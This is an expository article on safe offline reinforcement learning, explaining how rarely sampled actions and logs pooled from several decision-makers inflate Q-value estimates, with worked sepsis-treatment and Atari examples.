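# Safe offline reinforcement learning when actions are rarely sampled or have highly variable rewards

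## Learning from a fixed log of past decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use a fixed record of past decisions, made by people or programs, to find a better rule for making repeated decisions. In reinforcement learning generally, an agent takes a sequence of actions, the environment responds, and the agent looks for the rule that maximises expected total reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent usually gathers its own experience as it learns, but in the offline case it has only a log of states, actions and rewards, and nobody runs the new rule until learning has finished. Older papers call this "batch" reinforcement learning. "Off-policy" learning is a broader term for methods that can learn from data produced by a different rule, though these methods often collect more data as they learn (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement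 Learning*).

The restriction matters most where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where testing a half-trained treatment rule on patients is unacceptable, but hospitals already have long records of what physicians did and what happened next.

### A log of treatment decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Several groups have tried to learn dosing rules from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a log of 19,418 adult sepsis patients from this database.

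The **state** (s) is what the decision-maker knows when choosing. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), it summarises four hours of vital signs and laboratory values, along with demographic information. The **action** (a) is one of 25 dose combinations, which pair one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The **reward** (r) is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not, and is given only once, at the end of the stay.

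The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Hospital records omit some of this information, so the graph-based work treats the patient's condition as only partly observable. If doctors reserve vasopressors for patients who look worse in ways the record omits, the logged outcomes will understate the drug's benefit, and none of the definitions below corrects for this.

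A **policy** assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a|s). The **behaviour policy**, β, is the policy that chose the actions in the log. For clinical data, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines it as the pattern in how clinicians select treatments. Hospitals don't record these probabilities, so the researchers estimate them from the recorded pairs of states and actions.

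Rewards may come late, so most work weights them by a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1. The discounted total, or return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a learner tries to maximize the expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 that arrives 18 four-hour steps from now (three days) counts as 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83.

### Q-values and how to estimate them

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return from that state onward if the policy makes every decision. The **Q-value**, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return if the decision-maker first takes action a, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference is the **advantage**:

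A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

*Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2020) uses these definitions for Rerouted Behavior Improvement, an algorithm that limits changes toward actions that are rare in the log.

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) limits treatment to four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. The example here uses one state, sets γ to 1, and treats the invented figures in the table as the true ones. With rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, a survival rate p corresponds to a value of 2p − 1, so a Q-value of 0.60 means that 80% of patients survive.

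| Action | Behaviour policy β | Q-value under β | Advantage | Greedy step | A softer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fluids | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Vasopressors | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.12 | 1 | 0.30 |

Weighting the Q-values by β gives a state value of 0.48, or 74% survival. The Q-value of 0.40 for vasopressors means that 70% of patients survive if they get vasopressors now *and doctors then continue treating them as usual*. It doesn't measure how well vasopressors would work as the first step of a better plan.

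A learner has only the log, so it must estimate these numbers. The Monte Carlo method finds every patient in the log who received the action in that state and averages the returns that followed. If 60 such patients received fluids and 45 survived, the estimate is (45 − 15)/60 = 0.50. Sarafian and colleagues note that if a patient receives the same action in the same state more than once, only the first occurrence should count, so that the averaged returns are independent.

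Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end of the stay. It moves the estimate a little toward the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the policy under evaluation would take there, and α is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate for fluids is 0.50, the reward is 0, and the estimate four hours later is 0.70. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.52. Repeated passes through the log carry the final reward backwards, step by step, to the decisions that led to it.

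A Monte Carlo return includes all the luck of the rest of the stay, so it varies a great deal from patient to patient. A temporal-difference target includes less of that luck, but it relies on the next estimate (bootstrapping) and so includes any error in it. In exchange, it can evaluate a policy other than β, since a′ may come from any policy, whereas a plain average of logged returns yields only the Q-values of β. Q-learning, a widely used variant, uses the highest-valued next action as a′, so it tends to select next estimates that are too high. Sarafian and colleagues trained a neural network on Monte Carlo returns from a log of human Atari play, with roughly 1,000 recorded episodes for each of four games.

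### Improving on the behaviour policy

The usual way to improve on β is the **greedy step**, where the new policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value under β in each state. In the table, this means giving both treatments to every patient in this state, which raises survival there from 74% to 80%. By the policy improvement theorem, a greedy step taken in all states at once never lowers the value of any of them.

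So drastic a switch is not necessary. Sarafian and colleagues use a more general condition: a new policy π is at least as good as β if, in every state,

Σₐ π(a|s) A^β(s,a) ≥ 0

The reasoning goes one decision at a time. Let π make only the first decision and β all the later ones. The expected return is then V^β(s) plus the sum above, so it cannot be lower than V^β(s). Now let π make the second decision as well. In whatever state the patient has reached, the same inequality holds, and the return again cannot fall. Carrying this on to the end of the stay gives

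V^π(s) − V^β(s) = Σₛ′ ρ^π(s′|s) Σₐ π(a|s′) A^β(s′,a)

where ρ^π(s′|s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when π starts from s. Every term on the right is non-negative, and therefore so is the total. The behaviour policy itself meets the condition with a sum of exactly zero, because advantages average out to zero under the policy that defines them.

The last column of the table is a policy of this softer kind. It moves 0.05 of probability from "no treatment" to "both", and the sum comes to 0.025. This means survival rises by a little over one percentage point if the doctors make all later decisions, much less than the greedy step offers. Sarafian and colleagues also prove a version that needs only the order of the advantages. In this version, π improves on β or equals it if, in every state, the probability ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) never decreases from the action with the lowest advantage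 to the action with the highest. In the table, the ratios in that order are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.2.

These results hold for exact Q-values, but a learner has only estimates, and the theorems don't cover a policy that satisfies the inequality only for estimated advantages. If the learner estimates a Q-value of 0.70 for vasopressors when the true value is 0.40, the greedy step will put every patient in this state on vasopressors alone. The estimated survival rate would be 85%, but the actual rate would be 70%, four percentage points lower than under the original policy. Such an error is far more likely for an action that doctors choose one time in twenty than for one they choose daily.

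### Why the error stays in the log

An online learner that made the same mistake would soon correct it. It would prescribe vasopressors, about 70% of patients would survive, and its estimate would drift down from 0.70 until it fell below the 0.60 for both treatments together. The learner would then switch. The error leads to worse decisions while it lasts, but those decisions produce the data that corrects it. Underestimates are harder to correct because a learner avoids actions that look poor, so online methods try some actions at random.

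Offline learning lacks the first half of this loop. The learner can change its policy to choose the overrated action, but it can't try that action, and rereading the log provides no new outcomes to correct the 0.70. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) identifies this lack of self-correction as the reason overestimates can be catastrophic offline. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that temporal-difference updates make the errors accumulate, since each wrong estimate is used to compute the estimates for earlier states.

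Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent's learning depends on choosing its own actions. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. The "active" agent played and learned in the ordinary way. The "passive" agent had the same architecture and learned from the same batches of data in the same order, but it started from different random weights and did not choose any of the actions in the data. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average, and in about 12 of the games the passive agent's overestimates of action values kept growing.

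Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether bootstrapping was the root cause by computing the passive agent's learning targets from the active agent's estimates. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still did badly in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the problem starts with a neural network's poor estimates for actions the active agent rarely took, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. Making the active agent act at random more often, so that the data covered more of the alternatives, narrowed the gap. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), which studies agents that learn a model of their environment, likewise finds that training a second agent on an online agent's data does not give it the online agent's ability to correct itself. The second agent makes different mistakes from the ones that data corrected.

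Rarely sampled states cause problems as well as rarely sampled actions. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy can beat the logged behaviour only by departing from it, and it may then reach states that the log hardly contains. They illustrate this with a case that should be easy, in which the learner only has to imitate and every logged state is labelled with the best action. Suppose the learner errs at a rate ε on logged states. An early mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states, where that rate no longer applies, so the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over H decisions grows with H²ε. If it can collect new labelled data along its own path, the bound grows with Hε. For an error rate of 1% and 18 decisions, these terms are 3.24 and 0.18.

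An offline learner therefore has to decide how far its policy should depart from the logged actions. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, observe that tying a policy tightly to those actions can miss useful improvements, while tying it loosely can lead it into regions where its value estimates extrapolate poorly.

### What "safe" means here

If nobody can try the new policy during learning, whoever deploys it will want some assurance beforehand. **Safe policy improvement** is a precise form of that assurance. In the version of Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, an algorithm receives a log and the behaviour policy, and must return a new policy π such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

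performance of π ≥ performance of β − ζ

Performance is the expected return from the starting state, ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. If the behaviour policy's performance is 0.48, as in the table, with ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the new policy must score at least 0.46 (73% survival) for at least 95 of every 100 logs that the same doctors might have produced. δ covers only the chance variation between logs, because performance already averages over whether individual patients live.

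Other work uses "safe" differently. *SAFER* (2022) counts safety violations per step, so a safe agent is one that seldom does something its designers have ruled out. A policy can pass the test of Wienhöft and colleagues while constantly breaking such rules, provided that it maintains its expected return. It can also harm some people while improving the average. For example, if a new policy saves five patients in a hundred who would have died under the old one but loses three who would have lived, average survival rises by two percentage points even though the policy harmed those three. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm relative to a reference policy and searches for policies that reduce it, which is a separate requirement from maintaining the average.

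The guarantee only compares a policy with β, so a safe policy can still be bad. An exact copy of β always passes, with the full margin ζ to spare. If a ward saves 40% of its patients when 80% could be saved, a new policy that also saves 40% counts as safe.

Sarafian and colleagues use "safe" more loosely than Wienhöft and colleagues do. Their analysis bounds how much the loss from wrong Q-values can vary, and their experiments test whether the new policy outscores the old one, but they do not state a ζ and a δ that the algorithm is guaranteed to meet.

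## How rarely sampled actions produce false improvements

The sepsis example used an assumed value for how much the learner overrated vasopressors. The likely size of such an error, and the chance that it causes a greedy step to pick the wrong action, depend largely on how often each action appears in the log.

### The standard error of a Q-value

If the returns for action a in state s have standard deviation σ, and the log holds n independent ones, the Monte Carlo estimate has variance σ²/n. With N_s visits to the state, the log will hold about N_s β(a|s) examples of the action. The standard error of the estimated Q-value, as Sarafian and colleagues give it, is therefore

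SE(s,a) = σ(s,a) / √(N_s β(a|s))

If two actions' returns vary equally and one action is sampled a hundred times less often, the estimate of its average return has a standard error ten times as large. Sarafian and colleagues add that the standard deviation of returns, σ, stays above zero even in a deterministic environment, because the behaviour policy's later choices vary.

Suppose the log contains 100 patients in the state from the sepsis table. Sixty receive fluids. With 75% survival, their returns have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the standard error of their mean return is 0.11. Only five receive vasopressors alone, and the standard error of their mean return is 0.41, which is larger than the assumed overestimate of 0.30. With 70% survival, all five patients survive in about 17% of such logs (0.7⁵). The estimated Q-value is then 1.00, and a greedy step gives vasopressors alone to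 every patient in this state.

The formula uses the expected number of samples, so it understates the error for very rare actions. If β is 0.01 and the log has 100 visits to the state, the expected number is one, but 37% of such logs contain no sample of the action, which leaves nothing to average. A neural network will still produce a Q-value for the missing action by extrapolating from other data, and the formula does not describe the error in that value.

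Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, separated this kind of error from the effects of chance in sampling. In eight small simulated problems, he gave Q-learning access to every possible transition and varied only how often training used each one. Networks performed worse when training concentrated on the optimal policy's actions than when it was spread more evenly over the alternatives. Training rarely on some actions can therefore hurt performance even when the data include every transition.

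### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

A hypothetical log records 1,000 visits to one state with eleven possible actions, each of which earns a single reward. The behaviour policy took one action 900 times and each of the other ten actions 10 times. The true mean reward is 0.9 for the common action and 0.5 for each rare one. The reward's standard deviation is 1 for every action, so the standard error of the sample mean is 0.033 for the common action and 0.316 for each rare one.

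A rare action overtakes the common one if its average comes out roughly 0.4 too high, or 1.26 standard errors. With normally distributed averages, a particular rare action does this in about one log in ten. But there are ten of them, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − Φ(0.4/0.316)¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.897¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about two logs out of three, then, a greedy step abandons the best action for a worse one. Averaging over all the logs that the behaviour policy might have produced gives these values:

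| Policy | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Greedy step | 1.02 | 0.64 |

The learned policy is estimated to improve on the behaviour policy by 0.16, but it actually performs 0.22 worse. Even the optimal policy would gain only 0.04, because the behaviour policy already took the best action nine times out of ten.

Each of the eleven estimates is unbiased, but choosing the highest introduces bias, since a high estimate may reflect a good action, good luck, or both. This bias is called the **winner's curse**. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, its true value is lower than estimated on average.

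Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the action with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. If i is that action and j is the truly best action, then the estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is no higher than that of j. The error for i, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error for j. The log does not affect which action is best, so the error for j averages zero, and the error for i averages zero or more.

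Ben-Haim also reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for options with equal true values and equally noisy estimates. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The overestimate is smaller when the errors are positively correlated. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always match, and the overestimate then disappears on average.

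In the eleven-action example, nearly all the sampling error that misleads a greedy step comes from the rare actions. If the behaviour policy had spread its 1,000 visits evenly, each action would have had about 91 samples, and a greedy step would have gone wrong in at most 3.5% of logs. With the original proportions, it would go wrong in about 6% of logs even after 4,000 visits.

A learner that ignored the rewards and always took the most common action would have been right every time. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can be the better strategy more generally. In one-state problems where the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time, the expected loss from picking the most common action shrinks exponentially as the log grows, which is the best achievable rate. But it isn't known in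 advance whether the most common action is the best one, and if it isn't, imitation repeats the behaviour policy's mistake.

The learner also cannot detect the error from the log if it uses the same estimates to choose the policy and to judge it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. When they optimised the assignment and scored it by predicted outcomes, the estimated employment gains were around 60%. They also sampled 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and 53 of them relied on this kind of scoring.

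In the eleven-action example, choosing an action with one half of the log and evaluating it with the other would reveal the loss, because plain averages are unbiased. But the half used for choosing would contain only five samples of each rare action, and the greedy step would then pick a worse action in about 87% of logs. With predictive models, splitting the log may not remove the false gain. Bastani and colleagues point out that such models usually shrink their estimates where data are scarce, and models fitted to separate halves can share the resulting bias.

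### The improvement penalty

Sarafian and colleagues extend the analysis from one choice to a whole sequence of decisions. Let ε(s,a) = Q^β(s,a) − Q̂^β(s,a) be the true Q-value minus its estimate, so that ε is negative for an overrated action. Suppose π satisfies their ranking condition for an improvement, but with estimated advantages in place of the true ones. Their theorem says that

V^π(s) − V^β(s) ≥ −E(s)

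E(s) = Σₛ′ ρ^π(s′|s) Σₐ ε(s′,a) [β(a|s′) − π(a|s′)]

They call E(s) the **improvement penalty**. An overrated action adds to it if π takes that action more often than β did, because both factors in the product are then negative. An underrated action adds to it if π takes that action less often.

The theorem follows quickly from the identity in the previous section, which expresses V^π − V^β as a sum of advantages over the states that π visits. Within one state, the probabilities of each policy add up to one, so

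Σₐ π A^β = Σₐ (π − β) Q^β = Σₐ (π − β) Q̂^β + Σₐ (π − β) ε

The term with Q̂^β is the improvement the learner calculates from its estimates, and by assumption it is never negative. Dropping it leaves the error term, and summing that over the visited states gives −E(s). An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018), uses a longer derivation. It starts from the estimated Q-values and applies the evaluation step for π repeatedly until the values converge to Q^π, tracking the error at each step.

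The shorter proof also shows that the true improvement exactly equals the estimated improvement minus the penalty, when both are summed over the states π visits. For the greedy step in the eleven-action example, the estimated improvement averages 0.164 and the penalty averages 0.388, so the true improvement averages −0.224.

Now suppose someone fixes π before seeing the log. Each action's term in the penalty is then a constant times ε, and the variance of ε is the squared standard error. The variance of the term is

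ρ^π(s′|s)² × σ²(s′,a)/N_s′ × (β(a|s′) − π(a|s′))² / β(a|s′)

The last factor shows why the same change in probability is riskier for a rare action. Raising an action's probability by 0.10 gives a ratio of 0.02 if the behaviour policy took that action 50% of the time, and 1.00 if it took it 1% of the time. If β is zero and π is not, the ratio is infinite.

Adding the ratios over all actions in a state gives a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the chi-squared divergence:

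Σₐ (π − β)²/β = Σₐ π²/β − 2Σₐ π + Σₐ β = Σₐ π²/β − 1 = χ²(π‖β)

The divergence χ²(π‖β) is also the variance of the probability ratio π/β over actions drawn from β, since that ratio has an average of one. In a one-state problem with independent errors and equal σ, the penalty's variance is exactly (σ²/N_s) χ²(π‖β). For a policy that always takes action a, the divergence is 1/β(a) − 1. In the example, this is 0.11 for the common action and 99 for a rare one, so the penalty's standard deviation is 0.011 for the common action and 0.315 for the rare one.

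Over many states, the errors are no longer independent because the same rewards enter several estimates. Sarafian and colleagues therefore give the sum of the terms' variances as a lower bound on the penalty's variance, and the square of the sum of their standard deviations as an upper bound. The upper bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but the lower bound doesn't hold in general.

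They justify the lower limit on the grounds that the errors are positively correlated, but such errors can cancel because β − π is positive for some actions and negative for others. If the learner overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, that state contributes nothing to the penalty, however variable the individual estimates are. The case for restraint depends only on the upper limit, so this flaw barely weakens it.

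### When the same log determines the policy

The assumption that π is fixed is a more serious gap. If the policy is fixed in advance and the estimates are unbiased, overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the average penalty is zero. But an offline learner chooses π after seeing the estimates. In a one-state problem, the average penalty for a greedy step equals the average overestimate of the chosen action. By Ben-Haim's proof, this average cannot be negative, and it is positive if there is any chance that the learner picks an inferior action. The same proof covers a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value from any fixed set of policies, so restricting the set does not bring the average penalty to zero.

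The variance alone therefore understates the danger. For a switch to one rare action chosen in advance, the penalty would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.315. That switch would still be a poor decision, but its estimated value would show this on average. The greedy step has an average penalty of 0.39, and its estimated value does not show the loss.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect "spurious correlation". They split the performance gap between a learned policy and the optimal one into errors along the learned policy's path, errors along the optimal policy's path, and a remainder from imperfect optimisation. In a one-state problem, the optimal policy's errors average out because that policy does not depend on the log. The learned policy is chosen using the log, so it can favour a poorly covered action that happened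 to earn high rewards.

The ratio (β − π)²/β still matters when the policy depends on the log. Within one state, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σₐ (β − π) ε| ≤ √χ²(π‖β) × √(Σₐ β ε²)

This bound holds for every log and every π, however the learner chose π. The second factor does not depend on π, and with K actions of equal σ it averages at most σ√(K/N_s), or 0.105 in the example. If the learner may not raise or lower any action's probability by more than half, the divergence cannot exceed 0.25 and the average penalty is at most 0.052, compared with 0.39 for the unrestricted greedy step. The reroute constraint of Sarafian and colleagues limits probability ratios in this way.

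The formula also assumes that returns are independent, but returns from different episodes can be correlated even when only first occurrences count. For example, ten patients who received a rare treatment may all have had the same doctor afterwards. If the correlation between any two of their returns is 0.2, the variance of the average is 2.8 times what the formula gives, and the standard error rises from 0.316 to 0.53. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the standard error when a rare action's few samples come from one source.

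### How one bad estimate reaches other states

Temporal-difference learning can spread this error from the state where the rare action occurs to earlier states. Suppose an earlier state always leads to the eleven-action state, with no reward on the way. The earlier state's true value under the best policy is 0.9γ. The highest estimate in the eleven-action state averages 1.02, so Q-learning overestimates the earlier state's value by about 0.12γ on average. Even ten thousand visits to the earlier state would not correct this, because each update uses the same wrong estimate of the next state's value.

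The effect of a value error depends on which policy the updates evaluate. If the learner evaluates β, an error of 0.50 on an action with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.005 to the target on average, before discounting. If it evaluates a policy that always takes that action, the error adds the full 0.50.

Kumar uses a recursion to bound how errors accumulate. After each round of Q-learning, the total error for an action is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest error among the actions in the next state, averaged over possible next states. If every round adds 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the bound reaches about 1.7 after 18 rounds. In the sepsis example, where returns range from −1 to +1, an error of that size would make the estimate useless. This bound is a worst case, because errors of opposite sign may partly cancel, but choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates.

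Kumar reports an extreme case in which soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained on logs of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The resulting policies earned negative returns, while their estimated Q-values were huge and positive. Increasing the log from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples did not fix the problem. Kumar attributes it mainly to updates that use actions far from the expert's, and more expert data adds little information about those actions.

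Sarafian and colleagues argue that limiting (β − π)²/β restrains the penalty under temporal-difference learning too. They adapt a bound from Kearns and Singh (2000) for updates that use k steps of actual reward before turning to an estimate. After t passes through the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

[(1 − γᵏᵗ)/(1 − γ)] √(3 log(k/δ) / (N_s β(a|s))) + γᵏᵗ

The last term is the bias left over from the initial estimates, which shrinks with further passes. The square root contains the same count, N_s β(a|s), as the Monte Carlo formula, and their argument rests on this. However, the bound applies to the largest error over all states and actions, so it must use the count of the rarest state-action pair. A well-sampled action can inherit its error from a rare action several steps later, which the ratio in its own state does not measure. The argument for restraint therefore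 applies only partly to temporal-difference learning.

A single bad estimate can also ruin a whole trajectory when the policy is run. If the greedy step picks a bad action in 5% of states, independently across states, a patient who needs 18 decisions has a 60% chance of reaching at least one of those states. One mistake can lose much of the reward. In a video game, for example, an action that loses the last life also forfeits every point the player could still have scored.

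Sarafian and colleagues use this effect to explain a result from their experiments with logs of human Atari play. They tested a rule that limits how much total probability a policy can shift in each state but allows the whole shift to go to one rarely sampled action. In all four games, the resulting policies scored lower than a policy that imitated the average player.

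## What changes when several policies wrote the log

The error analysis so far treats β as a single policy, but few logs come from only one. A ward's records come from dozens of doctors, and a company that updates its recommendation software every month has a log that combines data from every past version. A learner can still compute one β from such a log by counting actions, but no single doctor or software version followed that β, which makes its Q-values harder to estimate.

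### The average policy

Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Safe Policy Learning from Observations*, define the **average policy** as the fraction of all visits to a state in which anyone took a given action:

β(a|s) = (records of a in s) / (records of s) = Σᵢ βⁱ(a|s) P(i|s)

Here βⁱ is the policy of contributor i, and its weight P(i|s) is that contributor's share of the visits to s. Contributors with long episodes therefore usually get more weight.

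Suppose a game has one state and two actions. The first scores a point and returns the player to the same state, and the second ends the game. An expert picks the first action 90% of the time and a novice 50%, and the log holds the same number of games from each. An expert's game visits the state 10 times on average and a novice's game visits it twice, so the expert supplies five-sixths of the records. The average policy therefore picks the first action with probability (10 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5)/12, or about 0.83.

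This policy scores the same as the average contributor, even though it gives the expert much more weight. The expert averages 9 points per game and the novice 1, for a mean of 5, and the average policy also scores 0.83/0.17 = 5. In each state, it takes actions in the same proportions as the log. Its expected visits to every state and action therefore match the log's average per episode, so its expected total reward matches too. This assumes undiscounted rewards, states that contain everything relevant, and a log large enough to give exact frequencies. If the two players were weighted equally, the probability would be 0.70 and the score only 2.3.

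Sarafian and colleagues use this weighting to explain why a network that copied pooled human play of the Atari game Qbert scored far above the average player. They assume that good games last longer and so carry more weight. In the idealised setting above, that weighting only reproduces the average score. It could raise the score above the average if the network applied what it learned from the late stages of long games to the early states that every player visits, but their experiment does not isolate this effect.

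Long episodes can also be the bad ones. In Taxi, a simulated grid where a driver must pick up and deliver a passenger in as few moves as possible, a driver who wanders for 100 moves adds ten times as many records to the log as one who finishes in 10.

### The mixing error

Estimating the average policy's Q-values is harder than estimating its probabilities. A Monte Carlo estimate needs complete returns, and in each logged episode a single contributor made all the later decisions. Averaging the returns that followed action a in state s therefore gives a blend of the contributors' own Q-values:

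Q^D(s,a) = Σᵢ P(i|s,a) Qⁱ(s,a)

The weight P(i|s,a) is contributor i's share of the records of action a in state s. A contributor that favours a dominates the average for that action, so the average mostly reflects how well that contributor acts afterwards. The **mixing error** is the difference between this average and the average policy's true Q-value.

Suppose an expert and a novice each reach state s once per episode, and the log holds the same number of episodes from each. After s, the expert earns 10 and the novice earns 2, whichever action they take there. The expert takes action a in s 20% of the time, and the novice takes it 2% of the time.

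| Action in s | Expert's share of the records | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20/0.22 = 91% | 9.27 |
| The alternative | 0.80/1.78 = 45% | 5.60 |

If both actions lead to the same next state, the average policy earns 6 from s after either one. Action a still looks about 3.7 better than the alternative, although it has no effect.

The sampling errors in the previous section shrink as visits accumulate, but this gap would still be 3.7 after a million visits. A similar problem arises when doctors reserve vasopressors for sicker patients, except that the hidden cause here is the skill of the person deciding.

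The mixing error can also make a harmful action look good. If action a reduced the return by one point, it would still look 2.7 points better than the alternative. A greedy step would then lower the value of s from 5.89 to 5. A policy that could raise the probability of a by at most half, from 11% to 16.5%, would lower the value by only 0.055.

Sarafian and colleagues prove that the blend, Q^D(s,a), is the exact Q-value of a policy that changes with time. For each k, the policy's mix k steps after (s,a) has the same proportions of contributors as the log's records at that point. If those proportions match the ones in the whole log for the same states, the blend is close to the average policy's Q-value. The match has to last for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In the example, the match fails immediately because the expert accounts for 91% of the play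 after a but only half of the log's episodes.

They also prove that, in general, a state's value under the blend differs from its value under the average policy by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99 this is 198 times that reward. Each value must lie within 100 times that reward of zero, so the two can't differ by more than 200 times it in any case, and the bound adds almost no information for long horizons.

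Their Taxi experiment is more informative. They simulated drivers who each played optimally in half of the states and chose at random 75% of the time in the other half. They compared the blend's ranking of the actions with the ranking given by the average policy's true Q-values. The rank correlation was very high for every number of drivers they tried, and it dropped only for discount factors close to 1. The ranking matters because their improvement step uses nothing else. But each driver was optimal in the same number of states, so knowing who took an action would probably not have helped much to predict how well the rest of the trip would go. A log that mixes experts with novices is a harder test. In the example above, the ranking is spurious, so a method that uses only rankings would still favour a.

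The loss function also matters. The 2018 version fits Q^D by minimising the absolute error against logged returns, and supports this with a proof that the loss is an upper bound on the true error. But the median minimises absolute error, so for the sepsis patients who received fluids, 75% of whom survived, the fitted value would be +1 instead of the mean, 0.50. The published version uses squared error, which the mean minimises. In that version, Sarafian and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled returns need not converge to the Q-values of β, though they report a small error in practice.

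If the log identifies which player produced each record, the learner can compare actions within each player's records and then average the differences. In the example both differences are zero, so the false advantage disappears. However, the comparison becomes less precise. With 100 visits from each player and returns with a standard deviation of 3, the novice's data contain only two records of a, and the standard error of the comparison rises from 0.68 to 1.14. Sarafian and colleagues rejected separate value estimates for each player because of this loss of precision and the computation required.

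### What temporal-difference estimation repairs

Temporal-difference learning can remove the mixing error without knowing which policy chose each action, because its updates do not use complete returns. If the state contains everything relevant, the recorded reward and next state depend on the action, not on which policy chose it, and the estimate for the next state pools records from all the policies. In the example, both actions lead to the same next state, so both get an estimate of 6.

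The repair is complete only for one-step updates that draw the next action from the average policy. Some of the error returns when an update uses k steps of actual reward, because those rewards follow one contributor's actions. Some also returns when the records omit a difference between contributors. For example, if the expert's patients are healthier in ways nobody wrote down, the next state depends on who acted as well as on the recorded state and action.

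However, errors can now spread from rare actions to earlier states. Which error is worse depends on the log. When the contributors are about equally skilled, the Monte Carlo blend adds little error, so avoiding bootstrapping is attractive. When their skill varies widely and every state has plenty of data, temporal-difference learning is more attractive.

A third option keeps the full returns but multiplies each one by β(a|s)/βⁱ(a|s) for every later decision, so that the weighted returns represent the average policy. This removes the mixing error in principle, but the ratios multiply. If the squared ratio averages 1.2 at each decision and the decisions are independent, the squared weight averages 27 after 18 decisions, compared with 1 for an unweighted return. A few episodes then dominate the estimate. The method also requires each contributor's action probabilities.

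### Actions that only the pooled log covers

Pooling also has a benefit. Suppose one doctor always gives fluids in a certain state and another always gives both treatments. Neither doctor's records alone allow a comparison, but the pooled records contain both actions.

The same applies across states. Suppose two Taxi drivers like those in the experiment are each optimal in exactly the states where the other is mostly random. In each state, the mostly random driver still picks the optimal action 37.5% of the time, because a random choice among Taxi's six actions is sometimes optimal. If both drivers visit every state equally often, the average policy takes the optimal action 69% of the time in every state and each other action about 6% of the time. A learner could assemble a policy that is optimal in every state, although neither driver's policy is.

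The mixing error is largest where only pooling provides coverage. If the expert always takes a and the novice always takes the alternative, the Monte Carlo averages are 10 and 2, and comparing the actions is the same as comparing the players. Comparisons within a contributor are impossible because neither player takes both actions, which leaves temporal-difference learning as the practical remedy.

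The difficulty in a one-step problem is variance. There is no mixing error because there are no later decisions. For example, an advertisement is equally likely to earn a click from a given reader whichever version of the software chose it.

### Estimators for several loggers

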